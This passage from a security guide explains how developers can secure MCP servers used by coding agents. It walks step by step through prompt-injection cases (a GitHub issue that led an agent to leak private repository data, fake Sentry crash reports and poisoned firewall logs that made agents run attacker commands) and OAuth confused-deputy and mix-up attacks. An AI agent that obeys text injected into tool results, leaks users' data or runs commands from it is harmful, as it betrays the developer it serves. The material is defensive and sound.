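| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | True | Treat the result as untrusted |

A host that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that could make destructive changes and return hostile text. But many servers provide no annotations, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

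Model Context Protocol recounts that when the maintainers discussed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what good a hint would do a client that couldn't trust it. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files, so the hint can't justify skipping an approval prompt.

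The maintainers kept the hints but required clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. They argue that hints can still inform policy. A company that writes its own servers knows whether the hints are accurate and can let its read-only tools run without prompts. A host can also combine hints with other evidence, including what the agent has already read.

A host can't safely rely on a tool's annotations to loosen its approval rules, but it can let them tighten the rules, because an attacker gains nothing by marking his own tool as destructive. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before it calls a tool annotated as destructive, even if the tool is also annotated as read-only.

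Another Codex setting relies on the riskier kind of hint. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a mode added in July 2026 that runs tools marked as read-only without asking and prompts for everything else. *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (Vaughan, 2026) warns that Codex doesn't check whether the marking is true, so the mode's safety depends on how well the user vets servers.

A tool on a remote server can leak whatever the agent puts into the request, even if its read-only hint is true. Invariant's poisoned calculator changed nothing on the user's machine, so its author could arguably have called it read-only, but it received the user's private files as an argument.

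### How often people approve without reading

An approval prompt helps only if the user reads it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts, most of them harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, because if only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them.

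A test with commands known to be dangerous is better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic ran this test on its own product and used it to justify a new default. Since August 2026, most individual and team plans have defaulted to Claude Code's auto mode, in which the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. The catch rate doesn't show how often the classifier interrupts harmless work. The classifier also missed 11% of commands in the test, and it may miss more when an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Still, the human testers did so badly that a user who clicks through prompts all day would probably be safer with the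 classifier.

Smaller studies suggest why people miss so much:

- *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 participants about their habits before an experiment on MCP permissions. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The sample is tiny, and people may not describe their own habits accurately.
- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so some reports involved both. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, doesn't show what the script will do.
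- *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, with less information than the user would get from a list of changes or a plan.

Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through prompts by reflex. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, which has little to do with safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the sounder point that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust, so a host shouldn't treat repeated approvals of a tool as a reason to stop asking.

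### Which calls still need a prompt

Fewer prompts should leave the developer more attention for each one, but this only helps if the host still prompts for harmful actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an approver who becomes less careful with each prompt. When the policy prompted only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Most of these attacks (25% of all sessions) used an action that the policy allowed without a prompt. The rates depend on assumptions about fatigue, so they don't predict what real users would do.

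For her three servers, the developer might choose these settings:

| Server | Tools switched on | Runs without asking | Asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting | Read issues, read pull requests, open a pull request | Reading | Opening a pull request |
| Error-tracking | Search errors, read a crash report | Both | Nothing |
| Diagram | `draw_schema` | Drawing into one project folder | Nothing |

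An ordinary session then has one or two prompts from these servers. The remaining prompt, for pull requests, matters because they publish text under her name. It should show the full description and every changed file so that she can notice a database password or a settings file that doesn't belong there. She lets the diagram tool run because she has read its code, and would have done so even without its author's read-only hint.

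The developer sets these rules for each tool instead of letting the host derive them from annotations. This also matters if she uses automatic review, because Codex's reviewer sees only actions that already need approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, whether an MCP call needs approval can depend on the tool's annotations, so a false read-only hint could help a call avoid review by both the developer and the automated reviewer. In Codex, she can set a server's default approval mode to `prompt` and then make exceptions.

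A narrow permission is also better than "Always Allow". *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which users could set limits such as "only send emails to addresses at this company". Users granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with ordinary prompts.

### How a server gets its credentials

A local server normally takes its credentials from its environment, the set of named values the host passes to it at startup. The developer should pass each server only the values it needs. The diagram server needs a database login that can read the schema, but not the code-hosting token.

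Remote servers usually use OAuth, in which a login has four steps:

1. The host sends the developer's browser to an authorization server, which handles logins for the service.
2. She logs in and approves a list of scopes, the permissions that the host has requested.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to an address that belongs to the host, with a short-lived authorization code.
4. The host exchanges the code for an access token and includes the token in its requests to the MCP server.

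She should read the list of scopes, because the server's operator largely decides what is on it. If the server doesn't specify the scopes needed for the first request, the protocol directs the client to request every scope the server lists as supported. The protocol therefore recommends that operators start with low-risk scopes and request others when the user first needs them. If her error-tracking server starts with read access and the agent later tries to delete a report, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The host may then ask her to log in again to grant it. She should decline unless she wanted a report deleted.

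Permissions tend to accumulate because a host that asks for a new scope is supposed to request the earlier ones as well, so that the agent keeps its existing access. After a few months, the user can disconnect the server, revoke its access at the service and log in again with fewer scopes.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong person. This can happen when a remote MCP server connects agents to a service run by another company. Suppose that a server gives agents access to a calendar service. The calendar company knows the server by one fixed ID, however many different hosts connect through it. Under the conditions that Model Context Protocol describes, an attack could then go as follows:

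1. A user connects her agent to the MCP server and approves the server's access to her calendar.
2. The calendar company stores a cookie in her browser to record that she has approved this ID.
3. An attacker registers a client of his own with the MCP server, gives his own web address as the place to send the authorization code, and sends her a link that starts a login for his client.
4. She clicks the link while her browser still has the cookie.
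5. The calendar company recognises the ID and skips its consent page.
6. The MCP server's authorization code goes to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token for the MCP server.
8. He can now use her calendar through the server as if he were her.

When the user let the MCP server access her calendar, she didn't approve the attacker's client. The specification therefore requires the server to record which clients each user has approved, and to ask for her consent to a new client before sending her to the calendar company. The consent page must name the client, list the scopes it requests and show the address that will receive the authorization code. The server must also reject any address that doesn't exactly match the one the client registered.

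The operator has to make this repair, because a user can't refuse consent if she never sees a consent page. But she can avoid login links she didn't request, and she can test the server by connecting a second host to it. If the server connects the new host to her calendar without showing a consent page that names that host, she should ask the operator why.

### Why a server may not pass a token along

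In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a token that wasn't issued for it and forwards the token to another service. The server's author doesn't have to obtain a separate token this way, but the specification forbids the practice.

A thief could use a token stolen from one service at every other service that accepts it. The MCP server can't reliably tell which client is calling, and the other service's logs may attribute the MCP server's requests to somebody else, which makes an attack harder to investigate. The client may also be able to use the same token directly with the other service, avoiding limits the MCP server should have applied.

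Model Context Protocol's rules require a host to name the MCP server when it requests a token, as they already did in June 2025. The server must reject tokens meant for any other recipient. To call another service, the server must get a separate token, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains.

These rules apply to remote servers. The developer's local code-hosting server breaks no rule when it takes a token from its environment and uses it with the code host that issued it. The rules also don't stop a malicious server from misusing a token it legitimately holds.

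### The issuer check and other changes in 2026

The July 2026 revision added a defence against mix-up attacks, in which a host sends an authorization code to the wrong authorization server. The danger is greater with MCP than with many other uses of OAuth because one host may connect to many servers, each with its own login. An attack could work like this:

1. The developer adds a malicious remote server, and her host starts a login with the attacker's authorization server.
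2. The attacker's server redirects her browser to the honest authorization server of a company she uses.
3. She recognises the company's page and logs in.
4. The honest server returns an authorization code to her host.
5. The host still thinks it is dealing with the attacker's server, so it sends the code there.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token to her account with the company.

PKCE, an OAuth protection, ties an authorization code to a secret that only the host knows. It doesn't prevent this attack by itself, because the host sends the secret to the attacker along with the code.

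*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed the remedy. The host records which authorization server it intends to use before it opens the browser. The honest server includes its identity, called the issuer, in its reply. The host must compare the two before step 5 and stop if they differ.

The defence works only if the honest server names itself as the issuer in its reply. Under Model Context Protocol, servers should do this but don't yet have to. If a server has announced that it supports the feature, the host must reject a reply without an issuer. The maintainers expect to make the issuer compulsory in a later version. The developer can't perform the check herself, so she should keep her host up to date and ask its maker whether the host supports the new rule.

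The revision also bars a host from reusing credentials from one authorization server with another. It deprecates dynamic client registration, which signs up new clients automatically. Zhou and colleagues found widespread flaws in this process, and Duende Software (2026) writes that it has numerous problems. In the replacement, a host identifies itself with a web address where its maker publishes a description of it. This proves who controls the address, but not which program on a laptop is waiting for the authorization code, so malware could still pose as a well-known host.

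The new version also lets clients attach information about themselves to each request. *The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri) warns operators not to base permissions on this information, because it isn't signed and an attacker could claim to be an administrator.

### A narrower token for the code-hosting server

Suppose that the developer created her code-hosting token a year ago and selected every permission because she didn't know which ones the server needed. It can read and write all 14 of her repositories, and it never expires. She replaces it as follows:

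1. She creates a token for the web service's repository alone. It can read code and issues, push branches and open pull requests, and it expires after 30 days. If her code host can't divide permissions this finely, she chooses the closest option.
2. She protects the main branch, so that nobody can change it without a review by a colleague.
3. She stores the token in her system's password store and has a small script pass it to the code-hosting server at launch. A token in a shell startup file would be as easy to steal as one in her host's settings.
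4. She tests the token. The agent should be able to read an issue in this repository and should get an error for any of her other private ones.
5. She revokes the old token, because anyone with a copy could otherwise continue to use it.

An attacker who takes control of the agent, or steals the token, can still do some damage:

| What the attacker wants to do | Old token | New token |
|---|---|---|
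| Copy private code from her other 13 repositories | Yes | No |
| Copy the code and issues in this repository | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the repository or change its settings | Yes | No |
| Change the main branch directly | Yes | No, because of the branch protection |
| Push harmful code to a new branch | Yes | Yes |
| Open pull requests in her name | Yes | Yes |
| Use a stolen copy on another computer | Until she revokes it | For up to 30 days, unless she revokes it sooner |

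The new branch can be dangerous because many projects build and test every branch automatically. The attacker's code could then run on the build system and read any secrets available there. The developer can require approval before such builds run or limit the secrets they can read. She could also remove the token's permission to push, then review the agent's changes and push the branches herself.

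The new token also lets the agent put information from outside the repository into a pull request. If the repository is public, a hostile instruction could make the agent expose a database password from the laptop this way. The approval prompt is the only safeguard, and it works only if the developer reads it.

She also has an SSH key in her home folder that can push to all 14 repositories. As long as the agent and the local servers can read that key, an attacker who controls any of them can use it instead of the new token.

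## Handling hostile content that reaches the agent through honest servers

The developer has vetted her servers and narrowed her code-hosting token's access, but an honest server can still pass on a stranger's text, as her error-tracking server does with crash reports. Strangers also write web pages, support tickets and issues on public repositories, and a database server can return whatever customers typed into a form. Most of this text doesn't exist when she approves a server, so she can't review it in advance.

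Invariant Labs used a malicious server to steal messages through an honest WhatsApp server. Willison then pointed out, in April 2025, that the attacker might not need the malicious server, because a stranger could send the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions.

### The issue that asked for more recognition

A month later, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described such an attack through GitHub's own server. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a demonstration account with one public repository, a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, which ran Claude 4 Opus. The attack went as follows:

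1. An attacker filed an issue on the public repository, as anyone on GitHub can. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, it complained that the project's author wasn't widely recognised, and asked for a passage based on the author's other repositories.
2. The account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent read the issue and then opened the private repositories.
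4. It put what it found into a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it. This included the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

This was a single demonstration, so it has no success rate. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, which gave the owner a chance to stop the attack. But the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow", according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

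Invariant Labs called this a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server, but also wrote that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub couldn't solve the problem with a patch. The second description is more accurate, since the owner's token permitted every call. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, partly as a defence against prompt injection. The scan might catch an access token being written to a pull request, but it would probably have missed this leak because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

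Invariant proposed a rule, enforced by its own product, that lets an agent use only one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the attack at the third step. The developer's new token already has much the same effect because it works for only one repository.

### A fake crash report with a fake remedy

In June 2026 the startup Tenet Security reported an attack it called agentjacking. It used Sentry, an error-tracking service similar to the developer's. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key with which any browser can submit an error report, though not read existing ones. The Hacker News (2026) describes the steps:

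1. The attacker copies the key from a website and submits a fake error.
2. The attacker formats the report so that part of it looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, and the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server.
4. The agent follows the advice and runs the attacker's command in the terminal, with the developer's privileges.

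Tenet's command downloaded Tenet's own package, which checked what an attacker could have reached. Sentry's server only delivered text. The harm came through the terminal, which the agent could already access.

Tenet reported a success rate of 85%, but published accounts differ on what this measures. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) applies it to several agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) applies it to Claude Code alone. The Hacker News reports that "over 100" organisations were tested, whereas TechSpective (2026) reports that agents at "over 100" organisations acted on the fake error. The attack therefore seems to have usually worked, but the 85% figure isn't defined precisely enough to compare with a benchmark.

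Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that could be used to submit a fake report. An organisation is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads its Sentry reports and can run commands, and Tenet's count doesn't show how many do.

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one specific string, which an attacker could avoid by changing the wording. Sentry has a point, because browsers must be able to report errors without logging in, but it could at least try to prevent reports from imitating its own advice.

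Tenet also told the agents in their system prompts to distrust tool output, but they still ran the command. Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective that an agent sees the fix as the result of its own investigation, so it does not apply the warning about outside data. This explanation is only an interpretation, but it fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer who is speaking from the style of a text.

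In August, Tenet demonstrated similar attacks through other monitoring services. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes one where Cloudflare's firewall blocked a web request containing hostile instructions but recorded it word for word in a log. When an analyst asked an agent to review the log, the agent followed the instructions and pointed the organisation's domain at the attacker's. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. The company sells protection against rogue agents, so it benefits from alarming results.

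In another of these attacks, Sentry's AI agent, Seer, read a false report and adopted its fake fix. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. An agent's summary therefore deserves no more trust than the text it summarises.

Text can become dangerous after an honest person has written it. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes researchers who registered a handful of unclaimed package names that appeared in files agents might read. The packages contacted the researchers' server when they ran. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other companies. According to the records, coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved in the installations.

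### Why the risk belongs to the session

An agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta. An attacker who controls any of that content can try to make the model read private data and send it out.

In the GitHub case, a single server supplied all three. Usually they are spread across several tools. Suppose that the developer's repository is private:

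| Tool | Private data | Text from strangers | A way out to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting server | The repository's code | None, if only colleagues can write there | None, if only colleagues can read there |
| Error-tracking server | Crash reports | Crash reports | None; her searches go to the company |
| Diagram server | The database schema | None, if it reads only the schema | None in the code she reviewed |
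| The host's own terminal | Every file her account can read | Web pages and packages it downloads | Any address the network allows |

None of the three servers has all three capabilities. But if the agent can use the terminal when it reads a crash report, a visitor's text in that report can lead it to send the developer's code to a stranger. The error-tracking server is the same whether or not the session includes a terminal. *Model Context Protocol* therefore calls the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server", and notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers.

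The trifecta describes the conditions for stealing data, but an attacker may instead want to delete a branch or install malware. That requires only untrusted text and a tool that can act on it, a combination Willison had also warned about. A coding agent with an unrestricted terminal is especially exposed because the terminal can provide private data, outward communication and the power to act. The attacker then only has to get text to the agent, which a single crash report can do.

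### What each remedy would have done to agentjacking

| Remedy | Effect on agentjacking | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | The agent that reads the report has no terminal | The developer must carry information across | Hostile text crosses in a file or a summary |
| Removing one capability | Blocking outward communication stops the download | The agent loses a useful tool | Another tool restores the capability |
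| Stricter approvals after untrusted text | The host asks before it runs the command | More prompts | The developer approves without reading |
| Tracking where data came from | The host blocks the command or asks about it | Fewer completed tasks | Somebody labels a source as trusted by mistake |

Separate sessions are the easiest to arrange, because the developer needs only her host's existing settings. But if the first agent writes its findings to a file and the second reads it, content from the crash report still reaches the agent with terminal access.

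Whether a developer should restrict an agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content or its outward communication depends on the task. An agent working on a public repository with no secrets in reach can do without private data, and one that only summarises issues doesn't need to publish anything. For most coding, outward communication is probably the easiest of the three to restrict, since the agent must read the code and often the bug report. But a web search or a pull request can also carry data out, so disabling one obvious tool may not be enough.

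A host could start a session with few approval prompts and add more once a tool has returned outside text. Model Context Protocol describes hosts that could treat such a session as tainted. They would need to identify which tools return outside text, and `openWorldHint` is the only existing annotation that indicates this. In early 2026, contributors had five open proposals for more annotations or related features, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. A developer whose host can't adjust approvals this way can switch to its strictest approval setting before asking about a crash report. She still has to notice a bad command, and approval fatigue makes that unreliable.

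### How FIDES follows data through a session

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them along as a program uses the data, and checks them before anything consequential happens. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind called FIDES. It works in five steps:

1. **It labels the data.** One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. The user's own request counts as trusted, and a stranger's text doesn't.
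2. **It combines the labels when data is combined.** The result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. If Ana, Ben and Chris may read one document, and Ben, Chris and Dana another, the readers of a text based on both are {Ana, Ben, Chris} ∩ {Ben, Chris, Dana} = {Ben, Chris}.
3. **It hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work.** FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading what is in it.
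4. **It lets a second model read the text.** This model has no tools, so an injected instruction can't make it act, although it can still make it give a wrong answer. The planning model can limit the answer to a yes or no, or to a choice from a list, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction.
5. **It checks every tool call against a policy.** Ordinary code does this, not a model. One rule permits a consequential call only if the decision to make it rests on trusted data. Another lets data leave only if every recipient may read it.

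Suppose the developer's host worked this way and she asked her agent to fix the checkout crash. The planning model would receive the crash report as a variable. It would prompt the second model to identify which of the project's source files the report concerned, and accept only a name from the list. Then it would open that file, find the error and propose a fix. A command hidden in the report would never reach the model that can use the terminal. A hostile report could still waste some time by making the second model choose the wrong file.

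If the agent tried to include the database password in the pull request, the rule on recipients would block it, because her colleagues can read the pull request but only she may read the password.

The third and fourth steps build on Willison's earlier idea of keeping untrusted data away from the model that has tools and having a second model, without tools, read it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a less restrictive design in which the second model may use tools, but the labels limit which ones it can call after it has read untrusted data.

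### Zero successful attacks, at a price

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. They used GPT-4o, now an old model, and also tested an ordinary agent with and without the same kind of policy checks. The table shows the number of successful injections, excluding those the researchers judged to be misclassified, and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

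| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped all the attacks for both agents. FIDES lost fewer tasks to the checks, because untrusted text hidden in a variable doesn't taint the whole conversation.

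Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent when both ran with checks, with averages of about 50% and 42% across the four settings. The ordinary agent without checks averaged about 84%, so switching from it to FIDES would have lowered completion by roughly 34 percentage points. Stronger models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, since o1 was better at working with variables. Today's models may do better still, but we can't tell by how much from these results.

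The researchers also got the zero knowing where the attacks would come from. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. In a real project, somebody has to decide whether a commit message or a log line is trusted, and the checks can't correct a wrong decision.

The researchers also excluded attacks that only altered a text, such as a summary, without changing what the agent did or leaking anything confidential. And they assumed that tool descriptions were trustworthy, so FIDES doesn't replace a review of a server's tool definitions.

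### Can training solve the problem?

Model makers also train their models to ignore injected instructions. This helps every user without extra effort on their part, and a developer choosing between two models has good reason to prefer the more resistant one.

But training does not guarantee that an agent will resist a reworded attack, and attackers can automate the rewording. *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. Tenet used one AI agent to write attacks on another, and according to SecurityWeek, each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept.

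An attacker can also aim at many targets at once. Suppose that all 2,388 organisations in Tenet's count had a suitable agent, that each agent read one fake report, and that only 1% followed it:

2,388 × 0.01 ≈ 24

The attacker would expect about 24 victims from sending some web requests, even though each organisation's model resisted 99% of attacks.

If a rule in ordinary code forbids installing software on the basis of untrusted text, an attacker can't get around it by rewording the text, because the rule, unlike a model, checks only where the text came from. The rule can still fail because of a wrong label or a bug, but the people who run the system can find and correct those. The developer should therefore count on a model's resistance to hostile text only to reduce incidents, and set permissions as if that resistance will sometimes fail.

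### Do data-flow rules block legitimate coding?

Programmers constantly use text and code from strangers, including documentation, error messages and packages. One objection is that developers will soon switch the protection off if a single web page stops an agent from running commands, and the losses in FIDES's results support this. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adds that existing methods can slow agents down substantially, and calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe.

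*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection with a system for the terminal, where labels are hardest to apply because a short command can start many programs. FLOWSH runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and network sources it actually reads, rather than trying to predict what it will do. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished, then applies them if the policy allows and otherwise asks the user. It checks network requests before they leave because they can't be undone. It also stores the labels with the files, so a downloaded file is still marked as untrusted in later sessions.

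FLOWSH needed fewer approvals than a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe, but it also completed fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task and completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks. On 17 office-style tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task and completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. In a separate test with nobody to approve anything, none of the attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

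These results answer much of the objection, since a loss of 8 to 10 points is far smaller than the loss with FIDES, although the tasks and models differ. But whether FLOWSH reduces approvals depends on what it replaces. Many developers let a permissive sandbox run without asking them anything, and they would see more prompts with FLOWSH.

Part of the objection would remain even if the technology improved. FIDES failed some banking tasks because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which its checks are meant to block. "Fix the bug described in this issue" is a similar request. No rule can both let a stranger's text decide what the agent does and prevent it from doing so. Installing a package poses the same problem. Sternberg argues that telling a legitimate new package from a malicious one takes knowledge of the business that model developers don't have.

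A person can resolve such cases by reading the issue and restating the task, so that the agent follows her instructions rather than a stranger's. This takes a minute for one bug, but it won't work for an agent that handles hundreds of issues overnight with nobody watching. Such an agent should have no access to secrets and no permission to publish or install anything.

### Two sessions for one crash

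FIDES and FLOWSH are systems for people who build hosts. With an ordinary host, the developer can get some of the same protection by dividing the work on the checkout crash:

1. **She lists the tools that return strangers' text.** Sternberg recommends starting with these. For her they are the error-tracking server, the terminal when it downloads something and, if a repository is public, the code-hosting server.
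2. **She investigates in one session.** It has the error-tracking server and read-only access to the source code, but no terminal, web access or code-hosting server. She asks what causes the crash.
3. **She restates the answer herself.** She might write that the checkout page fails when the basket is empty. She doesn't paste in the agent's summary, and she doesn't run any command it recommends, however much it looks like the tracking company's advice.
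4. **She fixes the bug in a new session.** This one has the terminal and the code-hosting server, but not the error-tracking server. If she needs a detail from the report, she looks it up on the company's website.

Given Tenet's fake report, the first agent might have repeated the attacker's command to the user, but it couldn't have run the command. The second agent would never have received the report. It could still encounter a hostile web page or package, because its terminal can reach the internet, and that terminal can also read every file in her account.

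## Isolating servers and responding to a compromise

The developer's code-hosting and diagram servers run under her account, so they can read every file in it, just as the agent's terminal can. She has checked both servers, but a dependency she never read could still be malicious. Isolating the servers limits how much malicious code can steal, and so how much she has to repair afterwards.

### Five places to run a local server

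| Where the server runs | What this protects | What it costs | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Files and addresses that the rules exclude | Little set-up, but some programs stop working | Rules that allow her whole home folder or every address |
| Separate user account | Private files in her own account | An extra account and some shared folders | A home folder that other accounts can read |
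| Container | Everything outside the folders she mounts | Docker or a similar tool, and an image to keep up to date | A mounted home folder or Docker socket |
| Virtual machine | The laptop's own operating system as well | Memory, set-up time and a second system to update | Shared folders and copied credentials |
| Remote host | The whole laptop | A machine to rent and secure | Unneeded credentials on the machine, or no login |

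In a restricted process, the operating system checks file access and network connections against a list of rules. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, an open-source tool still in beta, can start a server in such a process. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the runtime blocks network access and nearly all file writes until the developer configures it. The defaults still let a server read files, so the developer has to block read access to her home folder.

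Anthropic combines file rules with network rules because neither is enough alone. A server that can read an SSH key and reach the internet can send the key away. A server without network access that can write to any file could add a command to a shell startup file, and that command would later run without restrictions.

Running a server under a separate user account keeps it out of private files but doesn't limit its network access. This protection also depends on ordinary file permissions. The poisoned description in Trail of Bits' test led agents to open the home folder to every other account, which would remove the protection.

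A container has its own file system, plus whatever folders the developer mounts from her laptop. If she mounts her home folder, she exposes nearly everything she wanted to protect. Mounting the Docker socket, through which programs control Docker, is worse because the server could then start a second container with the laptop's whole disk mounted.

Containers and restricted processes share the kernel of the system they run on, so malware that exploits a kernel flaw may escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel. This much isolation is more than a small diagram tool needs, but it suits a program whose code the developer can't read.

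Running the server on a remote host keeps its code off the laptop. But the server must then accept requests over a network, and Zhou and colleagues found thousands of such servers without authentication.

With any of these choices, stolen data can still leave through an address that the network rules permit. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that a list of permitted addresses doesn't establish whether those addresses are trustworthy. For example, the code-hosting server has to reach the code host, so malware inside the server could upload stolen files to the attacker's own repository there.

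### What the hosts' own sandboxes cover

Several hosts have a built-in sandbox, but it may cover only the shell commands that the agent runs.

| Host | Sandbox for shell commands | Local MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off by default | Run outside it |
| Codex | On by default, without network access | Run under separate controls |
| Copilot sessions in VS Code | Allows outbound connections unless the user blocks them | Can run inside it, if the user configures this |
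| VS Code's own server settings | Separate from these settings | Can each run in a sandbox, on macOS and Linux |

According to Anthropic, local servers in Claude Code keep the user's full access even when the sandbox is on. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs the agent's commands without it. Setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead.

*Update README.md (#2564)*, a note for Codex's README, explains that calls to trusted MCP tools run outside Codex's sandbox because the user has chosen to trust these tools and they often need to reach outside services. These reasons justify letting a server contact its own service, but not letting it read SSH keys. *Codex CLI MCP Sandbox-State Metadata* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a later addition to Codex that informs servers of the current sandbox restrictions. A server can use this information to avoid planning work that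 would fail, but a malicious server can ignore it.

The preview of Copilot's sandbox that GitHub (2026) announced in June focused on shell commands. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, the sandbox can now also cover MCP servers. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* recommends running `/sandbox policy` to check which restrictions are in force.

When a developer turns on VS Code's sandbox for a server, VS Code automatically approves that server's tool calls, according to Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference*. This is reasonable for the diagram server, whose calls only produce a file, but it would be a mistake for the code-hosting server. A pull request takes effect on the code host's machines, which the laptop's sandbox doesn't control. The developer would also lose the prompt that lets her notice a database password in the pull request.

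In any other host, she can test what the sandbox covers by connecting a harmless server that tries to read a dummy file in her home folder.

### A container for the diagram server

The sandbox runtime would take the least work, but it may not suit the diagram server, which has to read a database schema. Claude Code's sandbox is built on the same runtime, and Anthropic warns that most database drivers can't connect from inside that sandbox, even to a permitted address, because they ignore the proxy it uses for permitted traffic. The diagram server would probably have the same problem.

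The developer's test database already runs in a container, so she puts the server in another one:

1. She mounts the frozen installation as read-only, so that the server can't change its own code.
2. She mounts one empty folder for finished diagrams and lets the server write there. Her host must not load any settings from this folder.
3. She connects the server and the database through a private container network with no route to the internet.
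4. She passes in a database login that can read only the schema, and no other credentials.
5. She runs the server as an ordinary user, without the Docker socket.

Before connecting the server, she opens a shell in an identical container and tries to read her SSH key and fetch a web page. Both attempts should fail. She still treats the diagrams as untrusted files, because an SVG image can contain a script that runs when a browser opens it.

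### A confined server and an unconfined terminal

Suppose that the diagram server is malicious. It can't read her keys or contact its author from inside its container. But it can return an error message with a false claim that a program on her laptop is out of date, along with a command to repair it. The agent may then run the command in its terminal, which is outside the container, and the attack would succeed even though the container worked as intended.

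The agent therefore needs limits of its own. The developer can run the whole host in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, which puts the terminal, the file tools and the local servers behind one boundary. This protects the rest of the laptop but not anything inside the boundary. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's credentials. Keeping the diagram server in its own container is safer because the server then can't read the agent's files.

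The host's settings are another weak point. Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folders, even inside the sandbox runtime. Anthropic warns that a session with this access could add an MCP server that runs without restrictions the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. The runtime blocks some of these changes, such as edits to `.mcp.json` at the top of the project, but the user has to block the others.

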